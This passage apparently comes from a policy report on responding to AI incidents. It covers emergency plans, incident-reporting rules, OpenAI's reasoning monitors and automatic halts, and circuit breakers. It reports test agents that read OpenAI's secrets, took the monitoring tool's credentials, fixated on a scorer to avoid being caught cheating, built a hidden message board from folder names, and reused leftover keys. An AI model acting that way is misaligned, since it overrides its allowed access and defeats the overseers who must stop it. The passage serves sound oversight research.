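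China's national emergency plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This gives officials a reason to prepare a fast response, but does not ensure one.

Many other governments would have no reports to act on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined jurisdictions other than the United States and China. Of its 105 records on serious-incident reporting, 78 confirm that no rule exists, and the other 27 contain a duty or recommendation to report. The study lists 44 British provisions on AI governance, but only two concern incident reporting.

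For incidents that cross borders, Chatham House recommends protocols that international organisations can activate without negotiating a new agreement during a crisis. It suggests, for example, that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, extend its crisis arrangements to cover financial market shocks caused by AI. Such protocols could cut the time spent finding the right foreign official, but they would not give that official any power over a developer.

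### Halting a system without waiting for a report

A nuclear operator can shut down a reactor without waiting for the regulator's permission. Automatic protection systems can do it in seconds, and the operator reports the shutdown within hours. Some AI researchers and developers want comparable mechanisms for AI systems, which would allow the most urgent decision, whether to shut down a system, to be made before a report is filed and handled.

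OpenAI said in August that it was expanding the monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages do not respond within "a short period of time". It is also developing tools to halt every evaluation of a given type across the company.

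If everything worked, a dangerous test would stop about an hour after the monitors noticed it. On 19 July, that would have been at about 13:03, well before the agents finished reading OpenAI's secrets at 14:43. That day's alert came from a different kind of monitoring tool, so the new rule might not have applied exactly. Even so, the agents needed 13 hours at Hugging Face, which is much longer than an hour but shorter than any legal deadline for AI developers.

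The automatic halt applies only when staff fail to answer an alert, which is a significant gap. On 27 June OpenAI's responders answered, investigated and let the test continue. The expectation to pause might have changed their decision, since the scanning was real. But people under pressure to finish a hacking test could easily persuade themselves that an alert about hacking is a false alarm. A duty to tell somebody outside the company within 24 hours would be most useful in that situation.

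A halt also has to work when the agents are trying to defeat it. On 19 July they obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's own monitoring tool. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's reviewers, was surprised by how obsessively the agents thought about the scorer that might catch them cheating. She called relying only on more secure test environments a "losing battle", because agents will keep getting better at finding holes in them. The halt switch should therefore run on machines that the agents cannot reach, and developers should test it against agents that try to keep working.

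*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends two kinds of response to much larger emergencies. It recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that suspend trading on stock markets, for when AI systems get out of control by accident, for example by interacting faster than people can supervise. For when an AI deliberately works against human control, the paper recommends increasingly severe measures that officials authorise, up to shutting down networks or power. It warns that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions.

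The July agents partly fit both categories. They were trying to pass a test rather than seize control, which suggests using a circuit breaker. But they also adapted. Within three days of OpenAI bringing its rebuilt server online, they had created a new message board out of folder names. Gruetzemacher's advice to eliminate a threat before relaxing containment would have helped. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and on 19 July agents running on another model used keys that earlier agents had left behind.

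An AI system is easiest to halt automatically during internal testing, when no customers depend on it. A false alarm then wastes some computing time and delays a result. Stopping a product that hospitals and banks use could itself cause an emergency, so developers and officials will want people to make that decision, and those people will need a report. A developer can sometimes suspend only the accounts involved, as Anthropic did with suspected Chinese state hackers in 2025.
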